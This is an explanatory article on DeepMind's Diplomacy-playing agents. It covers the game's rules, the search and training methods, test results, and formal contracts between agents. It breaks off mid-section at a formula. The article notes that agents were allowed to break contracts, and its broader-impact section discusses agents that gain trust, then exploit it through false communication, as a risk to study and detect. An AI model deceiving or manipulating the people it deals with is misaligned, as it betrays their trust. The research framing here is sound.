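# DeepMind's Diplomacy agents: negotiation, contracts and broken promises between AI systems

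## The game of Diplomacy and why its promises are hard to trust

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each commanding one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War, compete for control of the continent. Allan Calhamer designed it in the 1950s. The game uses no dice and all armies are equally strong, so a player usually needs another's help to advance. Players spend much of a game negotiating for that help. They may promise one another anything, and no rule obliges them to keep a promise.

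AI researchers have worked on Diplomacy since the 1980s. Between 2020 and 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of agents, or programs that choose their own moves, to play it. The earliest agents played without communicating. Later ones could agree on contracts about their next moves, and DeepMind then let some agents break those contracts and measured who gained. Meta's Cicero, from the same period, negotiated with human players in English.

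### Orders and support

The board is a map with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. The powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each starts with three centres and three units (armies or fleets), except Russia, which has four of each. The other 12 centres start unoccupied. A power can maintain one unit per centre, so gaining centres lets it build units and losing them can force it to disband some. Whoever controls 18 centres, a majority, wins alone. The surviving powers can also agree to a draw. In the large set of human games collected for *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), about 40% had a single winner and 60% ended in a draw.

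A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players talk for half an hour before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before each later one, in private if they like. They then secretly write an order for each of their units and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit with a hold order stays where it is. A move order sends a unit into a neighbouring province. A support order keeps a unit in place and adds its strength to another unit, which may belong to a different player. Fleets can also carry armies across water. Only one unit fits in a province, and when equal forces try to enter the same one, they all stay where they were, which players call a bounce.

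*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example that shows how much depends on support. France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich, Italy has one in Piedmont, and France wants Burgundy, which is empty.

| Orders | Strength at Burgundy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France moves Paris to Burgundy; Germany holds in Munich | France 1 | France enters |
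| Germany instead moves Munich to Burgundy | France 1, Germany 1 | Bounce |
| France adds support from Marseilles | France 2, Germany 1 | France enters |
| Italy adds a move from Piedmont to Marseilles | France 1, Germany 1 | Bounce |

The Italian army in the last row fails to take Marseilles because the French army there is equally strong and stays put. But even a failed attack on a supporting unit cancels its support, unless the attack comes from the province at which the support is aimed. The Italian army therefore decides who gets Burgundy without going near it. Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out, and France can get in only if Italy stays away, so both have a reason to talk to Italy before anyone writes an order.

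Support must also match the supported move exactly. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the Munich army moves to Tyrolia instead, the support has no effect. A player who wants another player's support therefore has to reveal the exact move, which is the information an enemy would most want.

### Why rivals make deals, and why they break them

Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, but two players can both improve their chances by helping each other. Suppose all seven begin with an equal chance of winning, about 14.3% each, and a pact between France and Italy raises both of them to 20%. The other five then share the remaining 60%, or 12% each. No pact could help both sides in a two-player game such as chess, because whatever helps one side hurts the other by the same amount. Game theorists call a game zero-sum if the players' gains and losses always cancel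 out. Diplomacy is zero-sum across all seven players, but any two of them can still gain a lot by cooperating at the others' expense.

A pact in Diplomacy is temporary, but no one sets its end date. According to Renegade Game Studios, "In order to win the game, a player must eventually stand alone." Both partners know this from the first turn, and each has to guess when the other will act on it.

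Simultaneous orders make promises even harder to trust. A player gains most by breaking a promise on the turn when the other side relies on it most. In the Burgundy example, suppose Italy has promised to leave Marseilles alone. If France believes this, it can move its Marseilles army into Burgundy, with support from Paris, and leave Marseilles empty. If Italy then moves from Piedmont to Marseilles, it takes, unopposed, one of only three centres where France can raise new units. France finds out when the players reveal their orders, too late to change its own. If France had distrusted Italy and kept the army in Marseilles, the same Italian move would have bounced.

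Players also gain from smaller lies. In one of the rulebook's examples, the Russian player tells Germany that a Russian army will leave Prussia. Germany orders its army in Berlin to Prussia and its fleet in Kiel to Berlin. The Russian army stays in Prussia, so neither German unit can move.

Players have a reason to keep their promises because the game continues after a betrayal. Everyone sees the orders once they are revealed, and the median human game that Anthony and colleagues examined lasted 20 rounds of movement, so a player who betrays a neighbour early may need that neighbour again. Paquette and colleagues describe each turn as a social dilemma, a conflict between what serves one player now and what serves the partnership. They also note that people betray others at bad moments or pursue grudges to their own detriment, so a player deciding whether to trust a promise has to consider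 the other player's possible misjudgments and grudges as well as their interests.

### Talk that binds nobody

Diplomacy players call communication "press", and the rules for it vary. In the standard version, press Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each round of moves. In public press, everyone sees every message. No-press Diplomacy forbids messages. Researchers added restricted press, in which players negotiate through a fixed formal protocol instead of ordinary language. One such protocol, part of a software framework called DAIDE, has 14 levels of vocabulary. At the level numbered 20, a program can propose peace, an alliance or particular orders.

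Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* that the legal moves are the same in press Diplomacy, where players can negotiate, and no-press Diplomacy, where they can't. A conversation therefore matters only if it leads somebody to choose different moves. Communication that has no direct effect on the game and commits nobody is called cheap talk. A binding agreement, by contrast, removes options. If Italy were bound to stay out of Marseilles, it could not order an attack there. The ordinary rules don't provide for binding agreements. DeepMind's researchers first studied negotiation with them, then dropped that assumption because, as Bachrach and Kramár (2022) observe in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, people outside the game also agree to things and then fail to do them.

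Human games suggest that messages matter even though players can ignore them. Paquette and colleagues found that support for other players' units made up 14.7% of support orders in games without messages (no-press) and 14.4% in games with them (press). They counted this support as effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. The effective share was 7.7% without messages, 12.1% with public messages and 23.6% with private ones, about three times the share without messages.

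Some of that gap probably arises because players who cannot speak use orders as signals. They propose an alliance by supporting a unit that needs no support, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. These support orders often have no effect on the board, which lowers the no-press figure. The people who choose silent games may also differ from those who choose to negotiate. Still, the pattern fits older results on cheap talk, which helps players coordinate when their interests overlap, as those of neighbours in Diplomacy often do for a while.

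### A game too large to search, with too many players to solve

The first obstacle for a computer is the size of the game. Anthony and colleagues put the number of legal joint actions, each a full set of orders from all seven players, at between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ per turn. They put the size of the game tree, which contains every way a game could unfold, at about 10⁹⁰⁰. For chess, they give fewer than 100 legal actions per turn and a game tree of 10¹²³.

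Anthony and colleagues got these estimates by replaying 21,831 human no-press games and counting the legal orders at each turn. On the first turn, 22 units have about ten options each, which gives some 10²² combinations. Later there are up to 34 units, and they stand closer together, so they have more moves to support. The median count for a round of movement is near 10⁴⁶. To estimate the size of the game tree, they multiplied the counts along each game and took the median. The result is rough, because many combinations lead to the same position, for instance when an army supports a move that nobody makes. The rules they used also set no limit on the number of turns, so strictly speaking the tree is infinite.

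Comparing the number of possible moves in Diplomacy and chess is a little unfair, because it counts the orders of seven players against the moves of one. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) cites an average of 26 valid orders per unit, so even a single player with ten units has about 10¹⁴ ways to fill in one order sheet.

Diplomacy has too many possible moves for a program to weigh them all, so modern agents rely on two neural networks. A policy network assigns a probability to each of a player's possible moves in a given position, which lets the agent consider only a handful of plausible ones. A value network estimates each player's chance of winning from a position, which lets the agent judge a move without playing the game to its end. Researchers can train these networks by imitation learning, adjusting them until their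 predictions match what people did in recorded games. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the program plays, receives a reward for good results and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led to them. This is called self-play when the opponents are copies of the program.

The second obstacle concerns what "playing well" means. A best response is the strategy that does best against given strategies of the other players, but it can do terribly against anyone who plays differently. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. When players move simultaneously, equilibrium strategies often have to be partly random, because opponents can exploit a player whose orders they can predict.

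In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is a good goal because it guarantees a player at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. If the game has several equilibria, the two players can take their strategies from different ones and the pair is still an equilibrium. Efficient methods exist to find one. A program can therefore work out its strategy in advance by playing against itself, without knowing whom it will meet.

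With seven players, these guarantees no longer hold. An equilibrium protects France only against one opponent changing strategy while the rest stay put, and two neighbours who change together can ruin it. Equilibria also stop being interchangeable. In one, France and Italy might jointly attack Germany, while in another, Italy and Germany might jointly attack France. If France plays its part in the first while Italy and Germany play theirs in the second, France commits armies to supporting an Italian advance that never comes and has to meet two invasions with what is left. Knowing the equilibria is little help to France unless it also knows what Italy intends, which Italy has reason to misrepresent.

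Diplomacy also weakens the theoretical guarantees of game-playing algorithms. Gray and colleagues, then at Facebook, used regret matching, a procedure behind the best poker programs that shifts probability towards the actions a player would have done better to choose. It converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and a few other special cases. Elsewhere it reaches only a weaker condition, under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Programs have won at poker with more than two players, but Anthony and colleagues rightly call that a milder case, because most players fold early, the hand usually comes down to two, and the rules forbid the collusion that is central to Diplomacy.

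A program can still play well. The Facebook agent ranked in the top 2% of human players in anonymous no-press games on a popular website. But its makers had to show this by experiment, and such an experiment only shows how well an agent plays against the opponents it faced.

### DipNet and the one-against-six test

The later agents all start from DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues built at the Mila institute in Montreal and the University of Michigan. Before DipNet, the strongest Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. DipNet is a policy network trained to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games. Around 105,000 of these were press games, in which players negotiate, but the data left out their messages, so DipNet learned largely from the moves of negotiating players without seeing what they had agreed.

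DipNet takes in the current board and the orders from the last round of movement, which show who has been helping or attacking whom. It then writes orders one unit at a time, basing each on the orders before it, so a unit in Marseilles can support the move just chosen for a unit in Paris. On games held back from training, DipNet predicted the human player's order for a unit 61% of the time when given the player's actual preceding orders, and 47.5% of the time when it relied on its own predictions of them. It predicted a power's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time.

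Because matching human moves does not guarantee winning, researchers also tested agents in games where one copy of agent A plays against six copies of agent B. If A is as good as B, it should win one game in seven, or 14.3%, and a rate clearly above that means A does well among copies of B. Anthony and colleagues assign the lone agent's country at random, which is sensible because Turkey won 7.2% of the games in the human collection and Italy only 3.6%. They score a win as 1 point and split the point equally among the survivors if a game runs out of time, so an agent equal to its opponents should still average 14.3%.

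A test that pits one copy of an agent against six copies of another has to run in both directions, because the lone player's result depends heavily on how the other six play. It may do well because they are easy to exploit, or badly because they happen to work well together. A single DipNet won 28.9% of games against six copies of Albert, the best of the hand-written programs, while a single Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets. Both results favour DipNet, and the margin is large enough to establish with a few hundred games.

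Paquette and colleagues then tried to improve DipNet through self-play reinforcement learning, with rewards for capturing centres and for winning, but it gained little strength. The retrained version won 14.0% of its games against six copies of the original, and the original won 6.2% against six copies of the retrained version, but in a mixed tournament their ratings were about level, with the original slightly ahead. (These percentages count only outright wins, so an equally strong player could score somewhat below one in seven, or 14.3%.) The program's style of play changed more than its strength. The retrained agents supported foreign units more often, but only 5.3% of that support was effective, compared with 10.2% for the version trained only to imitate people. Self-play seems to have reduced some of the cooperation that the network had learned from human games. DeepMind's researchers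 also found no significant improvement when they tried the same approach with a better network, so they looked for a different way to train.

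## How DeepMind trained an agent to play without communication

Self-play reinforcement learning had done little for DipNet, and it helped DeepMind's agent only for a while. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony and colleagues report that their network's win rate against its starting version rose for about three million training steps and then declined. They got much better results with policy iteration, a method that had already worked in Go and chess. The program searches for a better move in each position it meets, and the researchers then train the network to copy the moves it finds.

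The search methods used in Go and chess don't work for Diplomacy because they rely on players taking turns and choosing from at most a few hundred options. In Diplomacy, all seven players move at once, and each has far too many options to list. DeepMind's researchers therefore designed a new search procedure called Sampled Best Response.

### Choosing a move by sampling

Suppose the agent plays France. No computer can work out France's exact best response in a game of this size, but Sampled Best Response finds a rough substitute for one turn:

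1. Draw a set of candidate moves for France from a policy network. Each candidate is a complete order sheet.
2. Draw a few sets of orders for the other six players from a policy network that stands in for them.
3. Combine every candidate with every one of these samples, apply the rules to get the next position, and let the value network estimate France's prospects there.
4. Average the estimates for each candidate and play the candidate with the highest average.

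The average in the last step estimates what Anthony and colleagues call the one-turn value of a move. For player *i*, who considers the move *a*ᵢ in position *s*, it is

Qᵢ(aᵢ | s) = E[ Vᵢ( T(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) ) ]

Here a₋ᵢ is the moves of the other six players, drawn from the policy that represents them. T gives the position after all seven players' moves take effect, Vᵢ is the value of that position to player *i*, and E is the average over everything the others might do. The program can't compute that average, so it uses the mean over its samples.

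The Burgundy example from the previous section shows the arithmetic. France again has armies in Paris and Marseilles and wants Burgundy, but it could also send the Marseilles army to Spain, which contains a free supply centre. The program draws two candidates for France and three samples of what Germany and Italy might do. The values in this table are invented.

| Sampled orders | Candidate A: Paris to Burgundy, Marseilles supports | Candidate B: Paris to Burgundy, Marseilles to Spain |
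|---|---|---|
| Germany and Italy hold | France enters Burgundy: 0.20 | France enters Burgundy and Spain: 0.26 |
| Germany moves to Burgundy, Italy holds | France enters Burgundy: 0.20 | Bounce in Burgundy, France enters Spain: 0.18 |
| Germany moves to Burgundy, Italy moves to Marseilles | Bounce in Burgundy, France keeps Marseilles: 0.14 | Bounce in Burgundy, France enters Spain, Italy enters Marseilles: 0.07 |
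| Average | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The program plays candidate A, which gains less if the neighbours are peaceful but loses less if they aren't.

The agent tests both candidates against the same three samples. With separate samples, it might have tested B against only the peaceful neighbours and A against only the hostile ones, and B would then have scored 0.26 against A's 0.14 by luck.

The result still depends on which samples the program draws. If it had drawn only the first two rows, B would have won by 0.22 to 0.20. During training, DeepMind's agents drew 16 candidate moves for each player but only two samples of the opponents' orders per turn, so they must often have chosen a move they would have rejected with a larger sample.

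Sampled Best Response differs from a true best response in three ways. It improves the play of a single turn and relies on the value network to estimate the rest of the game. It considers only the candidate moves it has sampled, so it can't find a move that the policy network would almost never produce. And it uses only a few samples of what the opponents might do, instead of all the possibilities.

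The search also needs a good value network. Anthony and colleagues ran it on top of their human-imitation network, with a value network trained on human games. One copy of this combination did slightly better than the plain imitation network in games against six copies of that network, but the combination lost to every other agent in the comparison. A single DipNet won 38.6% of its games against six copies of the combination. Anthony and colleagues suspect that a value network trained on human games is inaccurate for the positions that arise when programs play each other.

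### Turning better moves into a better network

The researchers began by improving DipNet's design. They replaced its hand-designed features summarising who had been helping whom with the board as it stood at the last round of movement and the orders given since, from which the network learns what they imply. The new version predicted 62.5% of human orders in no-press games when given the player's preceding orders, compared with 58.0% for DeepMind's copy of DipNet.

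When the researchers removed the hand-designed features, the network predicted human players' moves slightly more accurately, but its score against six DipNets fell from 17.7% to 13.3%. People sometimes abandon online games, and the records then show all their units holding turn after turn. Anthony and colleagues think the new network, which could see the latest orders, had become better at recognising an abandoned game and continuing to hold every unit. They kept this network because their training method depends on accurate imitation and the search easily corrects this tendency to hold.

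From this starting point, training repeats a loop. Copies of the agent play against each other, using the Sampled Best Response search to choose their moves. The researchers then train the policy network to predict the moves that the search chose, and the value network to predict how the games ended. The new policy network can propose good moves without search, and in the next round it gives the search better candidates. The researchers save a new version of the networks after every 7.5 million steps of play.

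DeepMind had to end many games artificially because the agents had no way to agree on a draw. From the second year on, each game had a 5% chance per year of stopping. If a game stopped this way, the players received rewards in proportion to their supply centres. If a player won, it received the full reward of 1 and the others received nothing. The random stopping kept games about as long as human ones, and the proportional rewards gave agents that could no longer win an incentive to survive.

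### Which opponents to train against

The loop doesn't specify whose moves the search should sample for the opponents. The simplest choice is to sample from the latest version of the agent, which Anthony and colleagues call Iterated Best Response (IBR).

A program that learns only to beat its previous version can cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the first version plays rock, the second will play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again.

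Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, avoids this by responding to the opponent's whole history of play. In rock-paper-scissors, once paper has become common in that history, the program plays scissors until scissors becomes common in turn. It still switches between the three moves, but its overall mix approaches one third of each, the game's equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games generally, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

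That guarantee does not hold with more players. Anthony and colleagues prove that an idealised version of fictitious play, in which strategies change continuously rather than in steps, reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, the same weaker condition that regret matching reaches. The proof assumes exact best responses, so it gives a reason to use the method but does not guarantee anything about the agents DeepMind trained.

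They built two approximations of fictitious play, which they call Fictitious Play Policy Iteration, or FPPI.

| Variant | Opponents whose moves the search samples | What the new policy network imitates |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | The latest version | The latest best responses |
| FPPI-1 | The latest version, which approximates the average of past play | A mix of all best responses so far |
| FPPI-2 | A past version, chosen at random | The latest best responses |

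FPPI-1 stores the history inside a single network. Before each training game, the program picks an earlier round at random and recreates the best responses from that round, and the network learns from the resulting mixture. One drawback is that the network keeps imitating old moves after the program has found better ones.

Another drawback arises only with several opponents. Suppose France and Italy attacked Germany together in one old version of the agent, and both left Germany alone in another. A network that learns each player's average separately will also produce turns in which Italy attacks and France stays at home. The agent then prepares for a combination of moves that neither old version played.

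FPPI-2 keeps the old networks. Each time it samples the opponents, it picks one old version and draws all the players' moves from it, which preserves the correlations between those moves. It can still take its candidate moves and value estimates from the newest networks. The drawback is that no single network represents the average strategy that fictitious play is supposed to produce. DeepMind's main tests used the final networks.

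### A smaller game as a check

Diplomacy is too large for anyone to measure how far an agent is from equilibrium. Anthony and colleagues therefore tried the same ideas in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides coins among several fields. Whoever puts the most coins on a field wins it, and whoever wins the most fields wins the game. Ten coins can be divided among three fields in only 66 ways, so a computer can find exact best responses.

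A Blotto player who always divides their coins the same way can be beaten. For example, 4, 3 and 3 loses to 5, 4 and 1. With exact best responses, IBR made no progress in the two-player game, because each new version played a fixed division that the next one could beat. Fictitious play moved steadily towards equilibrium.

In some games, replacing the exact best response with the sampled one brought IBR about as close to equilibrium as the versions that average over past opponents. This is probably because sampling is random. As in the example with France, different samples favour different moves in the same position. A network that imitates these choices learns to vary its play instead of becoming predictable, as it would by imitating exact best responses.

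Sampling also saved time. In a two-player game with six fields, fictitious play with sampled responses took one second to reach the accuracy that the exact method reached after more than three hours. The sampled method then stopped improving, and in the smaller games the exact method overtook it given enough time. With few samples of the opponents' moves, the sampled method stopped further from equilibrium.

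This is a useful check on the mechanism, but Blotto lacks much of what makes Diplomacy hard. It lasts one turn, so the experiments needed no value network. In the version with many players, a move is also hard to aim at one opponent, whereas most attacks in Diplomacy target a specific player.

### Results in the one-against-six test

Anthony and colleagues trained each of the three main variants five times and put them through the one-against-six test. These are some of the average scores of the lone agent:

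| Lone agent | Against six DipNets | Against six FPPI-1 | Against six IBR | Against six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

One FPPI-2 agent scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of FPPI-2. A player equal to its opponents would score 14.3%, so both results favour FPPI-2. The margin of error is about half a percentage point, but it covers only chance variation between games, not variation between training runs.

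When one agent plays against six others trained by the same method, it comes from a different training run than the six. This probably explains why IBR and FPPI-2 score a little below 14.3% against themselves, since the six trained mostly with each other and not with the lone agent.

FPPI-2 had the best winrate against four of the six sets of opponents in Anthony and colleagues' full table, although they write that it "achieves the best winrate in 1v6 against each algorithm". It did worst of the three variants against six DipNets, where FPPI-1 scored 26.4%, and against six copies of DeepMind's own human-imitation network, where FPPI-2 scored 20.8%, FPPI-1 25.9% and IBR 25.8%. Anthony and colleagues are correct that every lone agent does worst against six copies of FPPI-2.

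A comparison of 15 variants of the training method suggests why the strongest agent isn't the best one to play against agents that imitate people. The variants differed, among other things, in where the search got its candidate moves. Those that took all of them from the latest network averaged 13.7% against six DipNets, no better than another DipNet would do. Taking half from the original human-imitation network raised the average to 21.4%. The best results, 26.0%, came from combining the human-imitation network with randomly chosen past versions, as FPPI-1 does. Against the other trained agents, however, the variants that combined the latest network with the human-imitation network did best, and FPPI-2 had the highest score of all 15.

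A single DipNet won only 0.5% of its games against six copies of one IBR variant, but a single copy of that variant among six DipNets scored 14.3%, which is what an equally strong player would get. Anthony and colleagues suggest that taking candidate moves from the human-imitation network keeps an agent's style close to DipNet's, so it can still play well among DipNets. This fits the general problem with equilibria in many-player games, where an agent that has learned to coordinate with similar agents may have habits that are of little use among players with different habits.

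### The dispute over a fair comparison

DeepMind started training from a network that imitated the same human games as DipNet, and first looked for strategies that did well against that network. One of the four reviewers of *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that this made DipNet a poor test of the agent's strength. The reviewer argued that if DipNet favoured the equivalent of rock in rock-paper-scissors, training might simply have found paper, which beats rock but isn't a stronger way to play.

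The reviewer admitted that the analogy was imperfect, since training continued for many rounds after the first, but the later rounds might have settled on a style that happened to work well against the starting point. The reviewer asked for games against Albert, the hand-written program that DipNet had beaten, because neither agent had trained against it.

DeepMind's researchers ran the test during the review. A lone DipNet scored about 39% against six Alberts, and a lone FPPI-2 agent about 75%. Paquette and colleagues had reported a lower figure for DipNet, but they counted only outright wins. The reviewer accepted the results as convincing evidence that the new agent was stronger, but still asked that the paper discuss the problem. The meta-reviewer, who summed up the reviews, judged that Anthony and colleagues had partly answered the concern and asked them to clarify how training starts.

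The agent did almost twice as well as DipNet against Albert, an unrelated program. This largely answers the reasonable objection that the agent had only learned to exploit DipNet, which wouldn't explain its advantage against Albert. However, Albert is a weak opponent, and DeepMind did not include people in these tests, so the result doesn't show how the agent would fare against them.

### Tests for steady improvement

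Training can produce versions of an agent that each beat the one before without improving overall. To check for this, Anthony and colleagues saved versions throughout a training run and played them against each other, with one copy of one version facing six of another. Nearly every version beat all its predecessors. In one FPPI-2 run, the fourth version beat the earlier ones but lost to later versions by wider margins than the earlier ones did. It had apparently learned a strategy that worked against older versions but made it vulnerable to newer ones.

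They also treated the choice between versions as a game in which each of seven players picks one saved version to play on its behalf and receives that version's score. The researchers computed an equilibrium of this game, allowing for players who usually but not always pick the better option. The equilibrium put most of its weight on recent versions, both for FPPI-2 and for IBR, even though IBR had trained only to beat its latest predecessor. If training had gone in circles, the weight should have been spread over many versions, as it is in rock, paper, scissors. The result agrees with the Blotto experiments, in which sampling made IBR work.

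Against six DipNets, the agents improved quickly and then levelled off, but they kept improving throughout training against a mixture of the 15 final agents from DeepMind's own variants. The reviewer who raised the rock-paper-scissors objection had expected an agent overfitted to DipNet to peak early against it and then decline, so the levelling off only weakly supports the suspicion of overfitting. But most of the evidence for steady progress comes from games between closely related agents, built on similar networks and the same human data.

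### How far an opponent can exploit the agents

A policy's exploitability is the margin by which an opponent that knows the policy can beat it. To measure it, Anthony and colleagues put one exploiter against six copies of a trained agent. The exploiter used Sampled Best Response and could sample the six agents' possible moves before choosing its own. The strongest exploiters won 48% of their games, more than three times the one-in-seven share expected of an equal player. Since the search finds only rough best responses, the true exploitability is probably higher. When the researchers gave the exploiter of FPPI-2 four samples per turn instead of two, its margin over an equal player rose from 0.34 to 0.41, equivalent to a win rate of about 55%.

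The exploiter had access that no ordinary opponent has. It was built with the knowledge that its six rivals were identical, could sample their intended moves every turn, and used the agent's own value network to evaluate positions. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can beat nearly every rival it meets and have large weaknesses, which training hardly reduced. A stronger search might well find more. The NeurIPS reviewer suggested training a separate agent by reinforcement learning against six fixed copies, and expected this to find better exploits than DeepMind's method did.

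The researchers also tried a more limited exploiter. It still drew a few samples from the agent's policy, but it took its candidates from the human-imitation network and its value estimates from an unrelated training run. It was meant to resemble human players, who had learned to exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. Training did help against this exploiter, and the final IBR and FPPI-2 agents were harder to exploit than the human-imitation network. With two samples per turn, the exploiter gained a margin of 0.06 over IBR, 0.07 over FPPI-2 and 0.19 over FPPI-1.

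An agent that resists such an exploiter doesn't necessarily play well. Anthony and colleagues point out that six agents could score well on this measure by following a prearranged script and uniting against any player who departs from it.

The agents were also easier to exploit when the researchers made them predictable by having them choose their most probable moves almost every time. Running the search during play, rather than relying on the network alone, made them harder to exploit and much stronger. A lone FPPI-2 agent that searched with more than 250 candidates per turn scored 35.0% against six FPPI-2 networks from other training runs, none of which used the search. Without the search, a lone agent scored 12.7%.

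### How the trained agents treat their neighbours

Anthony and colleagues ran 1,000 self-play games for each network and compared the first ten in-game years with those of human games, because win rates don't show whether an agent wins by cooperating or by attacking everyone in reach. They counted an order supporting another player's unit as successful if that unit made the matching move, or stayed put when the support was for holding. This is a looser standard than that of Paquette and colleagues, who asked whether the support had made a difference.

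The agents trained with DeepMind's method supported other players' holds much less often than the imitation networks did, but supported other players' moves much more often. Supporting a hold helps a neighbour defend territory, and supporting a move helps it take territory, often from a third player. The agents trained with the older reinforcement-learning method gave both kinds of support less often, though a larger share of their support succeeded.

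The researchers also measured peace between neighbours. They counted two powers as in conflict on a turn if either intruded on the other, for example by ordering a unit into a province the other occupied or into one of its supply centres. Among pairs close enough to intrude on each other, DeepMind's training lowered the share at peace. But relative to the overall level of conflict, two powers at peace on one turn were about as likely as before to stay at peace on the next. The older method reduced both the amount of peace and its persistence.

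DeepMind's agents became more aggressive, but their relations with neighbours did not turn into a series of unconnected attacks. This doesn't show that they trusted each other. A border can stay quiet because both sides expect to gain from it or because their armies are busy elsewhere, and the statistics can't separate the two. The agents could not propose or promise a truce, so any cooperation had to come from reading each other's orders.

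Later agents overtook this one in no-press play, among them the Facebook agent that Gray and colleagues built the same year.

### Manipulation as a foreseen risk

DeepMind's researchers wanted an agent that could play competently without communicating, partly as a basis for studying negotiation. In a statement on the work's broader impact, Anthony and colleagues judged the immediate risks to be small. Their method needs known rules and an accurate simulator, and it assumes that everyone can see the full position between turns, which is rarely true in business or logistics, let alone real conflicts.

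The DeepMind researchers were more concerned about agents that could talk. Such agents might learn to establish trust and then exploit it, and the work could help others build "manipulative agents that use false communication as a means to achieve their goals". They also saw a possible benefit, because a strong Diplomacy player has to find arrangements that help both sides even though each is tempted to exploit the other. They proposed using games like Diplomacy as a sandbox for watching manipulative behaviour emerge and learning to detect it before it appeared in real applications.

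## How the agents find and agree on contracts

DeepMind's agents could now play Diplomacy well without communicating, and the researchers wanted them to negotiate. Other programs could already negotiate through formal languages such as DAIDE, but they were bad at working out whether accepting a proposal would help them.

### Why earlier programs gained little from negotiating

*Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) reviews several of these programs. The designers of the Israeli Diplomat modelled it on a wartime government, with a "prime minister" module that handled all contact with other players and passed proposals to other modules for evaluation. A program called Diplomat held simulated auctions to decide who got a deal. It reportedly played worse than DumbBot, a simple program that doesn't negotiate. Diplominator treated help like a bank loan. It assigned a value to each favour, judged from a player's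 record whether they were likely to return it, and stopped helping players who had received too much help without returning it.

Diplominator valued favours using DumbBot's method of scoring provinces. A province's score depends on who owns it, how strong the owner is and how contested it is, with an adjustment for the neighbouring provinces. These scores are useful for choosing where to send an army, but they are a poor guide to the worth of a favour, which depends on the board position after all seven players have moved.

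In 2017 the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest for negotiating programs, added a league for Diplomacy. Entrants used a software framework called BANDANA, which offers two kinds of commitment. In an order commitment, a player promises to give a particular order in a particular season. In a demilitarised zone, several players promise to stay out of certain provinces for a season. For example, France, Germany and Italy might agree to stay out of Belgium in spring 1903. A deal can contain any number of each.

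The organisers made the task easier by supplying a ready-made module called D-Brane, which chose the moves for every program. Entrants had to write only the negotiating part, which decided which deals to propose and accept. D-Brane also carried out every deal its program had made, so no program could break one.

That was still hard. In earlier years, as Tan notes, the competition had given programs an explicit formula for the worth of any deal, and Diplomacy has no such formula. Tan's own entry, Agent Madoff, relied on rules of thumb. It gave each province 10 points if it contained a supply centre and 1 point if it didn't, added 0.3 times the points of the neighbouring provinces, and kept these scores for the whole game. When another player asked for support, it calculated a probability of saying yes. For a move into an empty province, this was

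0.3 × friendliness + 0.2 × (1 − strength) + 0.5 × (1 − need)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Friendliness rises when the other player supports Agent Madoff and falls twice as much when that player attacks it. Strength depends on how many centres the other player has, and need is how much Agent Madoff wants the unit for something else. Suppose a fairly friendly player (0.8) with five centres (a strength of about 0.18) asks for help from a unit that would otherwise hold (a need of 0.5). Agent Madoff accepts with a probability of 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.25, or about 65%.

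This formula does not depend on whether the supported move will succeed or whether the other player's unit will threaten Agent Madoff's own centres after moving.

Agent Madoff came second in the 2017 contest behind Frigate, a program by Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita, according to IIIA-CSIC's *BANDANA*, the framework's official page. The 2018 contest ended without a winner. De Jonge and colleagues analysed both contests and found that no negotiating program clearly beat a baseline that made no deals. Kawata and Fujita won the 2019 contest.

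People clearly benefit from negotiating in Diplomacy, so the most likely explanation for these results is that the programs couldn't distinguish good deals from bad ones.

### A contract as a limit on moves

DeepMind's agents could judge a deal by simulating the next turn with and without it, then comparing the value network's estimates. Kramár and colleagues built their negotiating agent, the Baseline Negotiator, around this comparison. They added negotiation algorithms to the no-press agent's policy and value networks without training the networks further.

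A contract in their system is an agreement between two players about the next turn only. If Aᵢ is the set of all moves open to player *i*, where a move is a complete order sheet, then a contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair

D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

in which Rᵢ is the part of Aᵢ that player *i* may still choose from, and Rⱼ is the same for player *j*. Any move outside these sets breaks the contract. In an example from Bachrach and Kramár, the contract forbids Red to move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and requires it to move another from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. The two players can give their remaining units any orders they like. A stricter contract can reduce each set to a single move, so that it fixes every order both players will give.

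The policy network knows nothing about contracts, but the program can make it obey one by masking, which means setting the probability of every forbidden move to zero. It then scales up the probabilities of the permitted moves so that they add up to 1 again:

π′ᵢ(a | s) = πᵢ(a | s) / (the sum of πᵢ(a′ | s) over all a′ in Rᵢ)

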